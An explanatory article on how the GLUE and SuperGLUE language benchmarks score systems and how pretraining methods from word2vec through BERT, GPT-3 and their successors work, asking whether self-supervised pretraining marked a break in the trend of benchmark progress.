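# NLP benchmark scores after the turn to self-supervised pretraining: a jump or a continued trend?

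## What do GLUE and SuperGLUE measure, and why does their history matter?

GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of English reading tests for computer programs. A group of researchers centred on New York University released GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, in April 2018 and the harder SuperGLUE in May 2019. Both became standard benchmarks in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Each combines a system's results on eight or nine tasks into one score out of 100 and includes a human baseline, the score a sample of human annotators got on the same tests.

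The history of GLUE and SuperGLUE matters mainly because the scores climbed so fast. The best system tested for GLUE's launch scored 70.0. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun, et al., 2019) reports that the leading entry on GLUE had reached 88.4 by early July 2019, above the human baseline of 87.1. During those months, NLP researchers were adopting self-supervised pretraining, of which Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT are the best-known early examples. The new methods may have broken with earlier progress, but scores on language tests had been rising for years before GLUE existed, so some of the climb might have come without them. Telling these possibilities apart takes some knowledge of what goes into the scores.

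### How a benchmark works

*Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* defines a benchmark as one or more datasets, one or more metrics, and a way to combine the results. GLUE and SuperGLUE are benchmark suites, each made up of several tasks whose scores are averaged into one.

One task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. People label thousands of sentences by hand, and the organisers divide them into training, development and test sets. Developers train their systems on the training set and use the smaller development set to compare versions and choose settings. The organisers publish the test sentences without the answers, so a developer who wants a score has to upload predictions to a website, which marks them and posts the result on a public leaderboard. The highest score so far is called the "state of the art".

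Teams can still work out hidden test answers if they can submit as many guesses as they like. GLUE's site therefore accepts only two submissions a day from each user, and SuperGLUE's adds a limit of six a month. How much this matters in practice is unclear. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle contests and found little sign that competitors had tuned their systems to the public test data. GLUE had a more basic weakness. Only four of its nine test sets had unpublished labels, so for the other five the leaderboard depended on entrants not looking up the answers.

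### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Self-supervised pretraining means training a model to predict parts of unlabelled text before training it on any particular task. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, compare it to a game in which a player guesses the next word of a passage and is told the right answer after each mistake. For the model, each correction also adjusts its internal numbers. BERT's training used a variant that hides a word in the middle of a sentence and has the model predict it from the words on both sides.

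Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task. For a first score on SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues took a separate copy of BERT for each task, put a simple classifier on top, and trained the two together for at most ten passes through that task's labelled examples. The model learns what the task is from the labels, but most of what it has learned about English comes from pretraining. This matters because some SuperGLUE tasks have only a few hundred labelled examples.

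### The tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled *GLUE* from existing datasets that NLP researchers already regarded as hard. They left out several popular tests that systems had nearly solved. Every task involves one sentence or a pair of sentences.

| GLUE task | What the system decides | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
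| SST-2 | Is a film-review sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 | accuracy, F1 |
| QQP | Are two questions from the website Quora equivalent? | 364,000 | 391,000 | accuracy, F1 |
| STS-B | How close in meaning are two sentences? | 7,000 | 1,400 | two correlation coefficients |
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 | accuracy |
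| QNLI | Does a Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to a question? | 105,000 | 5,400 | accuracy |
| RTE | Does one text entail another? | 2,500 | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WNLI | Which noun does a pronoun stand for? (recast as entailment) | 634 | 146 | accuracy |

RTE and MNLI test entailment, or whether a claim follows from a text. One RTE item pairs the claim "Christopher Reeve had an accident" with a news sentence reporting that his widow, Dana Reeve, had died of lung cancer at 44. The claim does not follow from the sentence. However, the actor did have a famous riding accident, so a system that relies on outside facts about him instead of the sentence will get this item wrong.

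In CoLA, the acceptability task, the system labels sentences from the linguistics literature, one at a time, as acceptable or unacceptable English. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) gives "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" as an acceptable sentence and "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" as an unacceptable one.

SuperGLUE's pronoun task comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed as a replacement for the Turing test. A standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small," "it" is the suitcase. Because the two versions differ by one word, tricks such as always choosing the nearest noun succeed on one and fail on the other. In one SuperGLUE item of this type, Mark tells Pete many lies about himself, which Pete includes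 in his book, and the next sentence is "He should have been more truthful." The system has to judge whether "he" is Pete. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that such puzzles seemed to require common sense when the challenge began, but that success on them turned out to be a poor measure of it.

The SuperGLUE team kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, RTE and the Winograd pronoun task, and received about thirty proposals for new ones through a public call. They discarded proposals with licensing problems or complicated formats, tested BERT and human annotators on the rest, and dropped tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. Some of the new tasks involve whole paragraphs.

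| SuperGLUE task | What the system decides | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a passage | 9,427 | accuracy |
| CB | Does a short text entail a claim embedded in it, contradict it, or neither? | 250 | accuracy, F1 |
| COPA | Which of two alternatives is the cause or effect of an event? | 400 | accuracy |
| MultiRC | Which candidate answers to a question about a paragraph are true? | 5,100 | F1, exact match |
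| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap in a statement about a news story? | 101,000 | F1, exact match |
| RTE | Does one text entail another? | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two contexts? | 6,000 | accuracy |
| WSC | Does a pronoun refer to a given noun? | 554 | accuracy |

Both suites also include hand-built diagnostic sets that test for things such as double negation or, in SuperGLUE, gender bias. The leaderboards show these results but leave them out of the average.

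GLUE and SuperGLUE scores measure how well a system picks the right label for short English texts after training on examples of the same kind. The benchmarks don't test writing, other languages, or specialist subjects such as medicine. SuperGLUE left out writing because of doubts about the available automatic measures of generated text.

### What the metrics do to a gain

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. In CoLA, about 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a program that labels every sentence "acceptable" has an accuracy of about 70%.

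F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true positives that the system finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low. The Matthews correlation uses all four cells of the table of right and wrong answers. With TP and TN for correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN for wrong ones, it is

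(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and guesses unrelated to the correct labels score 0 on average, even when one label is much more common. Warstadt and colleagues chose it for CoLA because accuracy and F1 favour systems biased towards the more common label.

A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 700 of 1,000 sentences are acceptable. System A labels every sentence acceptable. System B correctly labels 600 of the 700 acceptable sentences and 150 of the 300 unacceptable ones.

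| Metric (× 100) | System A | System B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| F1 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 0.4 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.0 | 37.8 | 37.8 |

The two systems and the sentences are the same in every row, yet B looks like hardly any advance by F1 and an enormous one by the Matthews correlation. GLUE's launch results showed a milder version of this effect. Wang and colleagues compared a network that used word embeddings (lists of numbers standing for words, the same in every sentence) with the same network using ELMo, an early pretrained model. ELMo raised accuracy on the sentiment task by 4.3 points, from 85.9 to 90.2, and the Matthews correlation on CoLA by 19.3 points, from 15.7 to 35.0. The difference between these gains comes partly from the tasks and partly from the metrics.

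### How the suite averages its tasks

Both suites compute an overall score by averaging the metrics within any task that has more than one, then taking the plain mean over tasks, so every task counts equally regardless of its size. Wang and colleagues explained in the SuperGLUE paper that they did this because they lacked a fair criterion for any other weighting.

Pooling all the questions would have been worse, because Quora question pairs make up more than nine-tenths of GLUE's test items and a pooled score would be close to a Quora score. But weighting tasks equally lets small tasks change the average a lot. Suppose a system scores 80 on eight tasks and 65 on a ninth, which has 146 questions. Its average is 78.3. If a new version answers 37 more of those 146 questions correctly and does no better on the other tasks, it scores 90 on the ninth task and its average rises to 81.1. If the questions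 were pooled in a suite as large as GLUE, those 37 answers would raise the score by less than a hundredth of a point.

When GLUE launched, no system beat the 65.1% on its WNLI task that comes from always giving the more common answer, and BERT-based systems did no better in 2018. By mid-2019, researchers who automatically generated extra training examples had reached 90.4%. That gain alone adds 2.8 points to the GLUE average, more than twice the leading system's 1.3-point lead over the human baseline at the time.

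In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) object to plain means because tasks with larger numbers have too much influence on the result. In their toy example, with six measures on which lower is better, system A has the best total only because it does best on the one measure that runs from 10 to 15. If the systems are instead ranked on each measure and the ranks are added up, A comes last.

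Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, went further and argued that humans return to first place on both GLUE and SuperGLUE under geometric or harmonic means, which a low score on any one task lowers more than it lowers an ordinary average. The claim does not hold up for SuperGLUE. Their table gives the human baseline a geometric mean of 88.7 and DeBERTa, a Microsoft successor to BERT, 87.6, but those means cover ten columns, including two diagnostic sets that the official score leaves out. Over the eight scored tasks alone, the geometric mean from their figures is 89.9 for DeBERTa and 89.1 for humans. With the diagnostic sets included, the ordinary average also puts humans ahead, by 89.4 to 88.3. Who leads on SuperGLUE therefore depends on which tests are averaged, and the type of mean makes no difference.

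### The question a forecaster would face

If someone at the end of 2017 had plotted the best scores on language tests by year and extended a line through them, how wrong would their predictions for 2018 and 2019 have been? Would the answer depend on the measure plotted?

The forecaster could be wrong by missing either a jump or a change of slope. A jump, known in the literature as a "discontinuity", is progress that arrives clearly earlier than the previous trend implied. Suppose a test had been improving by 2 points a year and stood at 70 in 2017. If it reaches 80 in 2018, it is four years ahead of trend, because the old rate would have taken until 2022. If it then resumes improving by 2 points a year, there has been only a jump. A change of slope is a lasting rise in the rate. The same test might instead gain 6 points a year from 2018 to 2020, and its lead over the old trend would grow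 from two years to six. The distinction matters for forecasting because a jump is a one-off gain, while a change of slope makes forecasts from the old trend worse each year.

GLUE and SuperGLUE alone cannot show whether scores jumped with self-supervised pretraining or continued an earlier trend, because neither existed before 2018. GLUE's first table of results already includes ELMo, and SuperGLUE's first serious entry was BERT, so the suites' average scores have no earlier trend for comparison. Some of the component datasets are older and have their own records (MRPC and the first RTE set date from the mid-2000s).

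Wang and colleagues chose tasks for both suites that the systems of the day did badly on, which guaranteed low first scores and plenty of room for improvement. When GLUE was launched, they judged that solving it was "beyond the capabilities of current models", and a year later they thought the gaps between BERT and people on SuperGLUE would be hard to close. These remarks are good evidence that the speed of the later gains surprised well-placed people, but weak evidence of a break in trend, because nobody attached a date or a rate to them.

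The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used for scores. A rise in accuracy from 60 to 62 removes one error in twenty, while a rise from 96 to 98 removes half of them, so a trend that is steady in accuracy points accelerates when measured by the share of errors removed. Moritz Hardt notes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings tend to replicate from one dataset to another, but absolute scores do not, even when the datasets are similar. Rankings can support the claim that BERT was better than earlier models, but "four years ahead of trend" depends on absolute scores and may not hold on another test.

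## How did the methods work, from word embeddings to BERT and GPT?

Between 2013 and 2020, NLP researchers found ways to transfer more from unlabelled text to labelled tasks. In 2013 a developer usually transferred only a table of word embeddings, which formed the bottom layer of the system. The layers above it started from random numbers and learned only from the labelled examples. By late 2018 a developer could copy an entire pretrained network, add one small layer on top and train for a few passes over the labelled examples. By 2020 some systems needed only a few solved examples in the input. Most of these advances changed what the model predicts during pretraining, what is transferred to the new task, or both.

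### Predicting the next word

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Multiplying the probabilities of the words that actually appear gives the probability of the whole passage. Gundersen recounts in *A History of Large Language Models* that early models counted how often each word followed the one or two words before it. Counting didn't work for longer contexts, because most long strings of words never occur even in a huge collection of text. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues replaced the counts with a neural network that learned the probabilities along with a list of numbers, or vector, for each word. Words with similar uses end up with similar vectors, so a model trained on "The cat is walking on the sidewalk" can give a sensible probability to the same sentence about a dog. But training was slow, and counting models were still the usual choice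 in practice in 2010.

Training adjusts the network's numbers, its parameters, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For next-word prediction over a text of T words the loss is

L(next word) = −(1/T) × Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given", so each term depends on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Gundersen's example is a sentence by Virginia Woolf, "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things." Here it is with made-up probabilities, starting from the second word:

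| Words so far | Next word | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | freedom | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Intellectual freedom | depends | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Intellectual freedom depends | upon | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Intellectual freedom depends upon | material | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Intellectual freedom depends upon material | things | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The average of the last column, 3.55, is the loss for this sentence. Raising e to that power gives the model's perplexity, about 35. If an adjustment to the network raises the probability of "depends" from 0.01 to 0.02, the value in its row falls by 0.69.

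### word2vec and GloVe

In January 2013 a Google team introduced word2vec, a method for learning good word vectors without the heavy computation of a full language model. Most of that computation took place in the network's hidden (middle) layer. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) removed this layer in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, accepting a cruder model that could train on far more text. Word2vec has two versions. The "continuous bag of words" version predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the words on either side (four before and four after worked best). The skip-gram version takes one word and predicts its neighbours.

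For a text of T words and a window of c words on each side, skip-gram training maximises

(1/T) × Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ), with j running from −c to c and leaving out 0.

With c = 1 and "depends" as the central word, the model tries to raise the probabilities of "freedom" and "upon". Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, define the probability of a neighbour o given a central word i as

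p(o | i) = exp(v′ₒ · vᵢ) ÷ Σ_w exp(v′_w · vᵢ).

Each word has two vectors, v for when it is the central word and v′ for when it is a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The sum at the bottom runs over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 words or more, so computing it at every step is too slow. Negative sampling, the team's faster substitute, trains the model to tell a true neighbour from a few words drawn at random. On large collections of text, two to five random words are enough.

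Words that keep similar company get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the vector for "France" were (2, 1) and the vector for "Spain" were (1, 2), the top of the fraction would be 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Each vector has length √5, so the similarity would be 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Real vectors are much longer. The set that Google published has 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases, learned from about 100 billion words of news. In the sample output for Google's *word2vec* tool, the nearest word to "france" is "spain" at 0.679, followed by "belgium" at 0.666. Germany comes ninth at 0.563.

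Adding and subtracting word vectors also gives sensible results. Madrid − Spain + France is closer to Paris than to any other word, excluding the three input words. Excluding them removes some of the most likely wrong answers.

GloVe, from Stanford University, reaches a similar table by counting. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from the observation that ratios of counts carry meaning. In six billion words of text, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratios are close to 1. GloVe chooses vectors that reproduce the logarithms of the counts by minimising

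J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)².

Xᵢⱼ is how often word j appears near word i, with closer occurrences counting for more. The b terms account for some words being common everywhere. The weight f rises until the count reaches 100 and then stays constant, so that very frequent pairs such as "of the" don't dominate. Pennington and colleagues argue that counting and predicting are not fundamentally different, since both use the same information about which words occur together.

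Either way, the new task receives a lookup table with one vector per word. Mikolov and colleagues pointed out that the vectors ignore word order and that the meaning of "Air Canada" can't be put together from "Air" and "Canada". Words with several senses are a further problem. The nearest neighbours of "play" in GloVe include "game", "players" and "football" but nothing from the theatre, and a system gets the same vector for "play" whether it is reading a drama review or a match report.

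### Pretraining a whole network in 2015

Combining words into sentences requires a network that can process sequences, which in the mid-2010s was typically a recurrent network. It processes one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises the text so far. The most popular kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has extra controls over what it keeps and discards.

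Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, applied the skip-gram idea to sentences. Their network compresses a sentence into one vector and uses it to predict, word by word, the sentences before and after. Given "I could see the cat on the steps", the network has to produce "I got back home" and "This was strange". They trained it on BookCorpus, a collection of 11,038 free books by unpublished writers, about 985 million words. They then kept its parameters fixed and trained a simple classifier on the sentence vectors. On MRPC, a news-paraphrase task later included in GLUE, this gave 73.0% accuracy, against 77.4% for the best system built for the task. The general-purpose encoder came fairly close, but it had to represent every sentence as a single vector and could not adapt to the task.

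Later that year, Dai and Le (2015) at Google pretrained an LSTM in two ways in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*. They trained it either to predict the next word or, as a "sequence autoencoder", to compress a document and then reproduce it. The word vectors and the LSTM's weights then became the starting point for a classifier, and training on the labelled examples adjusted all of them.

On film reviews from the website IMDb, an LSTM that started from random weights got 13.5% of the test reviews wrong. Starting from word2vec embeddings cut the error to 10.0%, and starting from the autoencoder cut it to 7.24%, slightly better than the previous record. The second improvement suggests that it helps to carry over what a network has learned about combining words, as well as about the words themselves. On a smaller set of reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the error fell from 20.3% with no outside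 text to 16.7% after pretraining on 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon.

This is nearly the recipe that BERT made famous three years later, but it did not catch on at once. Dai and Le suspected that next-word prediction was the weaker method, because the hidden state only has to look a few words ahead. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, attribute the slow adoption to how much data the method needed. With 10,000 labelled examples it overfitted, meaning that it learned their quirks instead of the general pattern, and it needed millions of documents from the task's own field to do well. Work on the idea continued. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, from November 2016, observes that both halves of a translation-style network resemble language models, and its method pretrains each half on unlabelled text before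 joining them.

### Contextual embeddings: CoVe and ELMo

A contextual embedding represents a word as a list of numbers that depends on the sentence around it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Word Representation Models* (2020) dates one early method, context2vec, to 2016. Context2vec replaced word2vec's average of the surrounding words with an LSTM that runs over the sentence in both directions.

CoVe, released in August 2017, took its network from machine translation. McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Learned in Translation*, trained a model at the software company Salesforce to translate English into German. They kept the half that processes the English sentence and discarded the half that writes the German. For each word in a new task, they joined the GloVe vector to the output of this translation network:

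w̃ = [GloVe(w); CoVe(w)].

The task's own model was then trained on the longer vector. More translation data gave better vectors. On SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, GloVe vectors alone scored 76.0 on the development set. Adding a translation network trained on 30,000 sentence pairs raised the score to 76.5, and one trained on about seven million pairs raised it to 79.5. The need for sentences that people had already translated limited the available training data, and it also means that CoVe's pretraining is not self-supervised.

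A language model can be trained on raw text alone. In May 2017, three months before CoVe, Peters, Ammar and colleagues used contextual embeddings from a pretrained language model to find names and phrases in sentences, in *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models*. Matthew Peters and a larger team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington then developed the approach into ELMo, which they described in February 2018.

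ELMo consists of two language models that share their word representations and their output layer. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other predicts each word from the words after it. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, train the two together by maximising

Σₖ [log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + log p(tₖ | tₖ₊₁, …, t_N)].

To predict the word "depends" in Woolf's sentence, the forward model uses "Intellectual freedom" and the backward model uses "upon material things". The training text contained about 30 million sentences.

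Every word then has three vectors: one from the input layer, which does not depend on context, and one from each of two LSTM layers. ELMo adds them up with weights:

ELMoₖ = γ × (s₀hₖ,₀ + s₁hₖ,₁ + s₂hₖ,₂).

The three weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Training on each new task sets its own values for these four numbers. This is useful because the first LSTM layer is better at telling nouns from verbs, while the second is better at picking out the sense of a word. CoVe and earlier language-model embeddings passed only the top layer to the task.

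ELMo separates the senses of "play". In a set of annotated sentences, the nearest match to a sentence about a baseball player who made a "spectacular play" is also about sport, while the nearest match to one about Olivia de Havilland and a Broadway play is about actors and their roles.

To use ELMo, a developer freezes the language model and feeds its vectors into an existing system, which still has to be trained on labelled examples. In most cases the ELMo team first trained the language model further on the new task's text, without the labels, to adapt it to the vocabulary. ELMo raised one strong system's score on SQuAD from 81.1 to 85.8. ELMo also helped when labelled data was scarce. In a task about who did what to whom, a system trained with ELMo on 1% of the examples matched the same system trained without ELMo on 10% of them. However, every task still needed its own architecture, and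 neither of ELMo's two language models used the text on both sides of a word at once.

### ULMFiT and the craft of fine-tuning

In January 2018, Howard and Ruder wrote that fine-tuning had so far been unsuccessful in NLP. They thought the idea was sound and the training technique at fault. A pretrained language model overfitted small datasets, and it suffered "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on the new task wipes out what the model learned before. Their method, ULMFiT, has three stages:

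1. Pretrain a three-layer LSTM to predict the next word on 103 million words of Wikipedia.
2. Continue next-word training on the text of the new task, without labels.
3. Add two small layers and train the whole thing as a classifier on the labelled examples.

Three techniques protect the pretrained parameters. Lower layers, which hold more general knowledge, change more slowly because each layer's learning rate is that of the layer above divided by 2.6. If the top layer's rate is 0.01, the next layer's is about 0.0038. The learning rate also rises quickly at the start of training and then falls slowly. In the third stage, training starts with only the top layer and adds one more layer with each pass through the data.

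ULMFiT beat the best published results on six text-classification datasets, using the same architecture and almost the same settings on all six. On IMDb reviews it cut the error rate from 5.9% to 4.6%. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it also had 50,000 unlabelled reviews for the second stage, it matched one trained on a hundred times as many. ULMFiT therefore did not need the millions of documents from the same field that Dai and Le's method did. But Howard and Ruder tested it only on classifying single texts, and most GLUE tasks involve pairs of sentences.

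### GPT: a transformer, fine-tuned whole

ULMFiT and ELMo both used LSTMs, which have to process the words of a text in order. Information from the first word of a paragraph reaches the fiftieth only by passing through every step between. In 2017 a Google team published the transformer, an architecture that replaces this recurrence with attention. Gundersen notes that translation systems already used attention, but that the Google team built a network almost entirely from it.

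Attention works on all the words at once. For each word, the network computes a score for how relevant every other word is and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The word's new vector is the weighted sum of vectors computed from all the words. In matrix form,

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V.

Q, K and V are three different projections of the word vectors, d is the number of entries in each K vector, and softmax turns scores into weights. In the sentence about the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase, a trained network might put a weight of 0.7 on "trophy" when it updates the vector for "it". The calculation doesn't depend on how far apart the words are, and a graphics processor can do it for all the words in parallel, which made much larger models practical.

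OpenAI's GPT, from June 2018, is a transformer with twelve layers and about 117 million parameters. It predicts the next word, and a mask on the attention weights keeps each word from using anything to its right. It was trained on a version of BookCorpus, the collection that Kiros and colleagues had used. In *Task-Independent Language Understanding*, a talk on GLUE's first year, Bowman listed how GPT differed from ELMo. GPT used a transformer, trained on long stretches of running text instead of isolated sentences, and was fine-tuned by updating the entire network while adding very few new parameters.

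GPT did not need a separate architecture for each task because OpenAI rewrote the tasks as single strings of text. For an entailment task such as RTE, the input is the text, a separator and then the claim, and a single new layer predicts the label from the vector at the last position. For a multiple-choice question, the network processes the question with each answer separately, and the new layer scores each pair. During fine-tuning, OpenAI also kept training the model on next-word prediction, at half weight, which helped guard against forgetting.

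GPT's vector for a word still reflected only the words to its left, a limitation that ELMo shared only in part. In a sentence that begins "Intellectual freedom depends", the vector for "freedom" did not reflect what freedom depends on.

### BERT: hidden words and sentence pairs

Simply removing GPT's mask would not have worked. If a network that predicts the next word can attend to the words on the right, it can look up the answer. BERT, which Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google released in October 2018, gets round this by hiding some of the words and predicting only those. If M is the set of hidden positions and w̃ is the text with those words hidden, the loss is

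L(masked word) = −(1/|M|) × Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w̃), with t running over the positions in M.

BERT hides about 15% of the words, so a sentence of six words loses about one. If that word is "depends", the input becomes "Intellectual freedom ___ upon material things". The word "upon" rules out most verbs except "depends", "rests", "relies" and a few others. If the model gives "depends" a probability of 0.4, the loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. The next-word model, which saw only "Intellectual freedom", had a loss of 4.61 for the same word. BERT's lower loss doesn't show that it is the better model, because predicting a word is easier with context on both sides. A disadvantage of BERT's method is that it gets only one prediction from the sentence, compared with five for the next-word model.

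When BERT's training selects a word for the network to predict, it replaces the word with a blank marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. Without this mixture, the network would learn to produce useful vectors only next to blanks, which don't appear in the texts of a real task.

BERT's second training task, next-sentence prediction, prepares it for tasks about pairs of texts. The input holds two stretches of text. The second follows the first in the source half the time and otherwise comes from elsewhere. The model predicts which is the case, using the vector of a special marker at the start of the input. Training adds this task's loss to the masked-word loss.

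Fine-tuning uses the same marker. To train BERT on RTE, a developer feeds in the text and the claim together and passes the marker's vector through a new layer with one output for each label. In the larger version of BERT, that vector has 1,024 numbers, so with two labels the new layer has 2 × 1,024 weights and two constants, or 2,050 parameters. Training on RTE's 2,500 examples then adjusts these along with the about 340 million pretrained parameters.

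### How later models changed BERT

Most later models on the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards kept BERT's general approach but changed the prediction task, the amount of training text or the architecture.

XLNet (June 2019), from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, addressed a weakness in how BERT predicts several hidden words at once. If both "material" and "things" are hidden, BERT predicts each without using its guess for the other. XLNet instead predicts one word after another, but in a shuffled order. It might predict "things" first, then "upon", then "Intellectual", then "depends", with each word keeping its true position in the sentence. By the time it reaches "depends", it can use words from both sides. Over many random orders, the model learns to predict each word from many different contexts. XLNet also trained on roughly ten times as much text as BERT.

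RoBERTa (July 2019), from Facebook and the University of Washington, kept BERT's architecture. Bowman sums up the changes as a simpler objective and more training data. The team dropped next-sentence prediction, chose new words to hide each time a passage was repeated, used larger batches, and trained for longer on 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16.

ALBERT, which Google released in September 2019, was designed to reduce the number of parameters. All its layers share the same weights, and its table of word vectors is much narrower than BERT's. These savings left room for wider layers. The largest ALBERT has vectors four times as long as those in the larger BERT, yet only about 235 million parameters. Sharing weights saves memory but doesn't reduce computation, because the model still has to run every layer. ALBERT also replaced next-sentence prediction, which was very easy for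 BERT, with the harder task of deciding whether two neighbouring passages are in the right order. A model can usually recognise a passage from another document by its topic, but topic doesn't help it detect that two neighbouring passages have been swapped.

Google's T5 (October 2019) turned every task into producing text from text. For CoLA, the model writes a word such as "acceptable", and for the sentence-similarity task it writes a number such as "3.8". The same network and loss can therefore handle classification, translation and summarization without a new output layer. In pretraining, T5 learns to fill in runs of words removed from a text. Given "Intellectual ___ upon material ___", it should produce "freedom depends" for the first gap and "things" for the second. Like translation systems, T5 has an encoder to process the input and a decoder to write the output. The largest version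 has 11 billion parameters, more than thirty times as many as BERT, and Google assembled about 750 gigabytes of cleaned web text to train it.

DeBERTa, which Microsoft first released in June 2020, changed the attention mechanism. BERT combines a word's meaning and position in one vector from the start. DeBERTa keeps separate vectors for a word's meaning and its distance from other words, and it computes attention scores from both. It adds the word's absolute position in the text only just before predicting the hidden words.

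### GPT-2, GPT-3 and prompting

OpenAI stayed with next-word prediction from left to right. GPT-2, from February 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI tested it on new tasks without fine-tuning. To get a summary, for example, the team put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue, because people on the internet often write that before a summary. The results were mostly well below those of systems built for the tasks.

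GPT-3 (May 2020) applied the idea with 175 billion parameters and a few examples in the input, or prompt. For RTE, a prompt can contain 32 solved examples, each with a text, a claim and the right answer, followed by a new text and claim with the answer missing. The model's prediction is the answer it gives the highest probability as the next word. The network stays unchanged, so the examples affect the answer only as context, like the earlier words of any passage.

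Prompting removed fine-tuning's need for hundreds or thousands of labelled examples and a separately trained copy of the model for each task. It also changes what a benchmark score means, because BERT's score on RTE reflects pretraining plus 2,500 labelled examples, while GPT-3's reflects pretraining plus 32.

### One line of methods, with overlaps

The table lists the methods by publication date and gives their sizes in parameters where a comparable figure exists. The published word2vec vectors contain 900 million numbers, more than BERT has parameters, but each word uses only 300 of them, so the two figures aren't comparable.

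| Method | Date | Architecture | Size | Training text | What the new task receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | January 2013 | one layer of word vectors | 3 million vectors of 300 numbers | about 100 billion words of news | word table |
| GloVe | 2014 | regression on word counts | 400,000 vectors of 300 numbers | 6 billion words of news and Wikipedia | word table |
| Skip-Thought | June 2015 | recurrent encoder and decoder | sentence vectors of 2,400 numbers | 985 million words of books | frozen sentence encoder |
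| Dai and Le | November 2015 | LSTM | 1,024 units | the task's own text, or up to 7.9 million reviews | whole network, fine-tuned |
| CoVe | August 2017 | two-layer LSTM, both directions | about 3.6 million | up to 7 million translated sentence pairs | frozen contextual embeddings |
| ULMFiT | January 2018 | three-layer LSTM | 1,150 units per layer | 103 million words of Wikipedia | whole network, fine-tuned |
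| ELMo | February 2018 | two-layer LSTMs, one per direction | about 100 million | 30 million sentences | weighted sum of frozen layers |
| GPT | June 2018 | transformer, left to right | 117 million | over 7,000 books | whole network, fine-tuned |
| BERT (large) | October 2018 | transformer, both directions | 340 million | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | whole network, fine-tuned |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | transformer, left to right | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | whole network, unchanged |
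| XLNet | June 2019 | transformer, shuffled order | similar to BERT | 33 billion word pieces | whole network, fine-tuned |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | as BERT | 355 million | 160 GB | whole network, fine-tuned |
| ALBERT | September 2019 | as BERT, with shared layers | 235 million | BERT's text, plus more for the best scores | whole network, fine-tuned |
| T5 | October 2019 | transformer encoder and decoder | 11 billion | 750 GB of web text | whole network, fine-tuned |
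| GPT-3 | May 2020 | transformer, left to right | 175 billion | 300 billion word pieces | whole network, unchanged |
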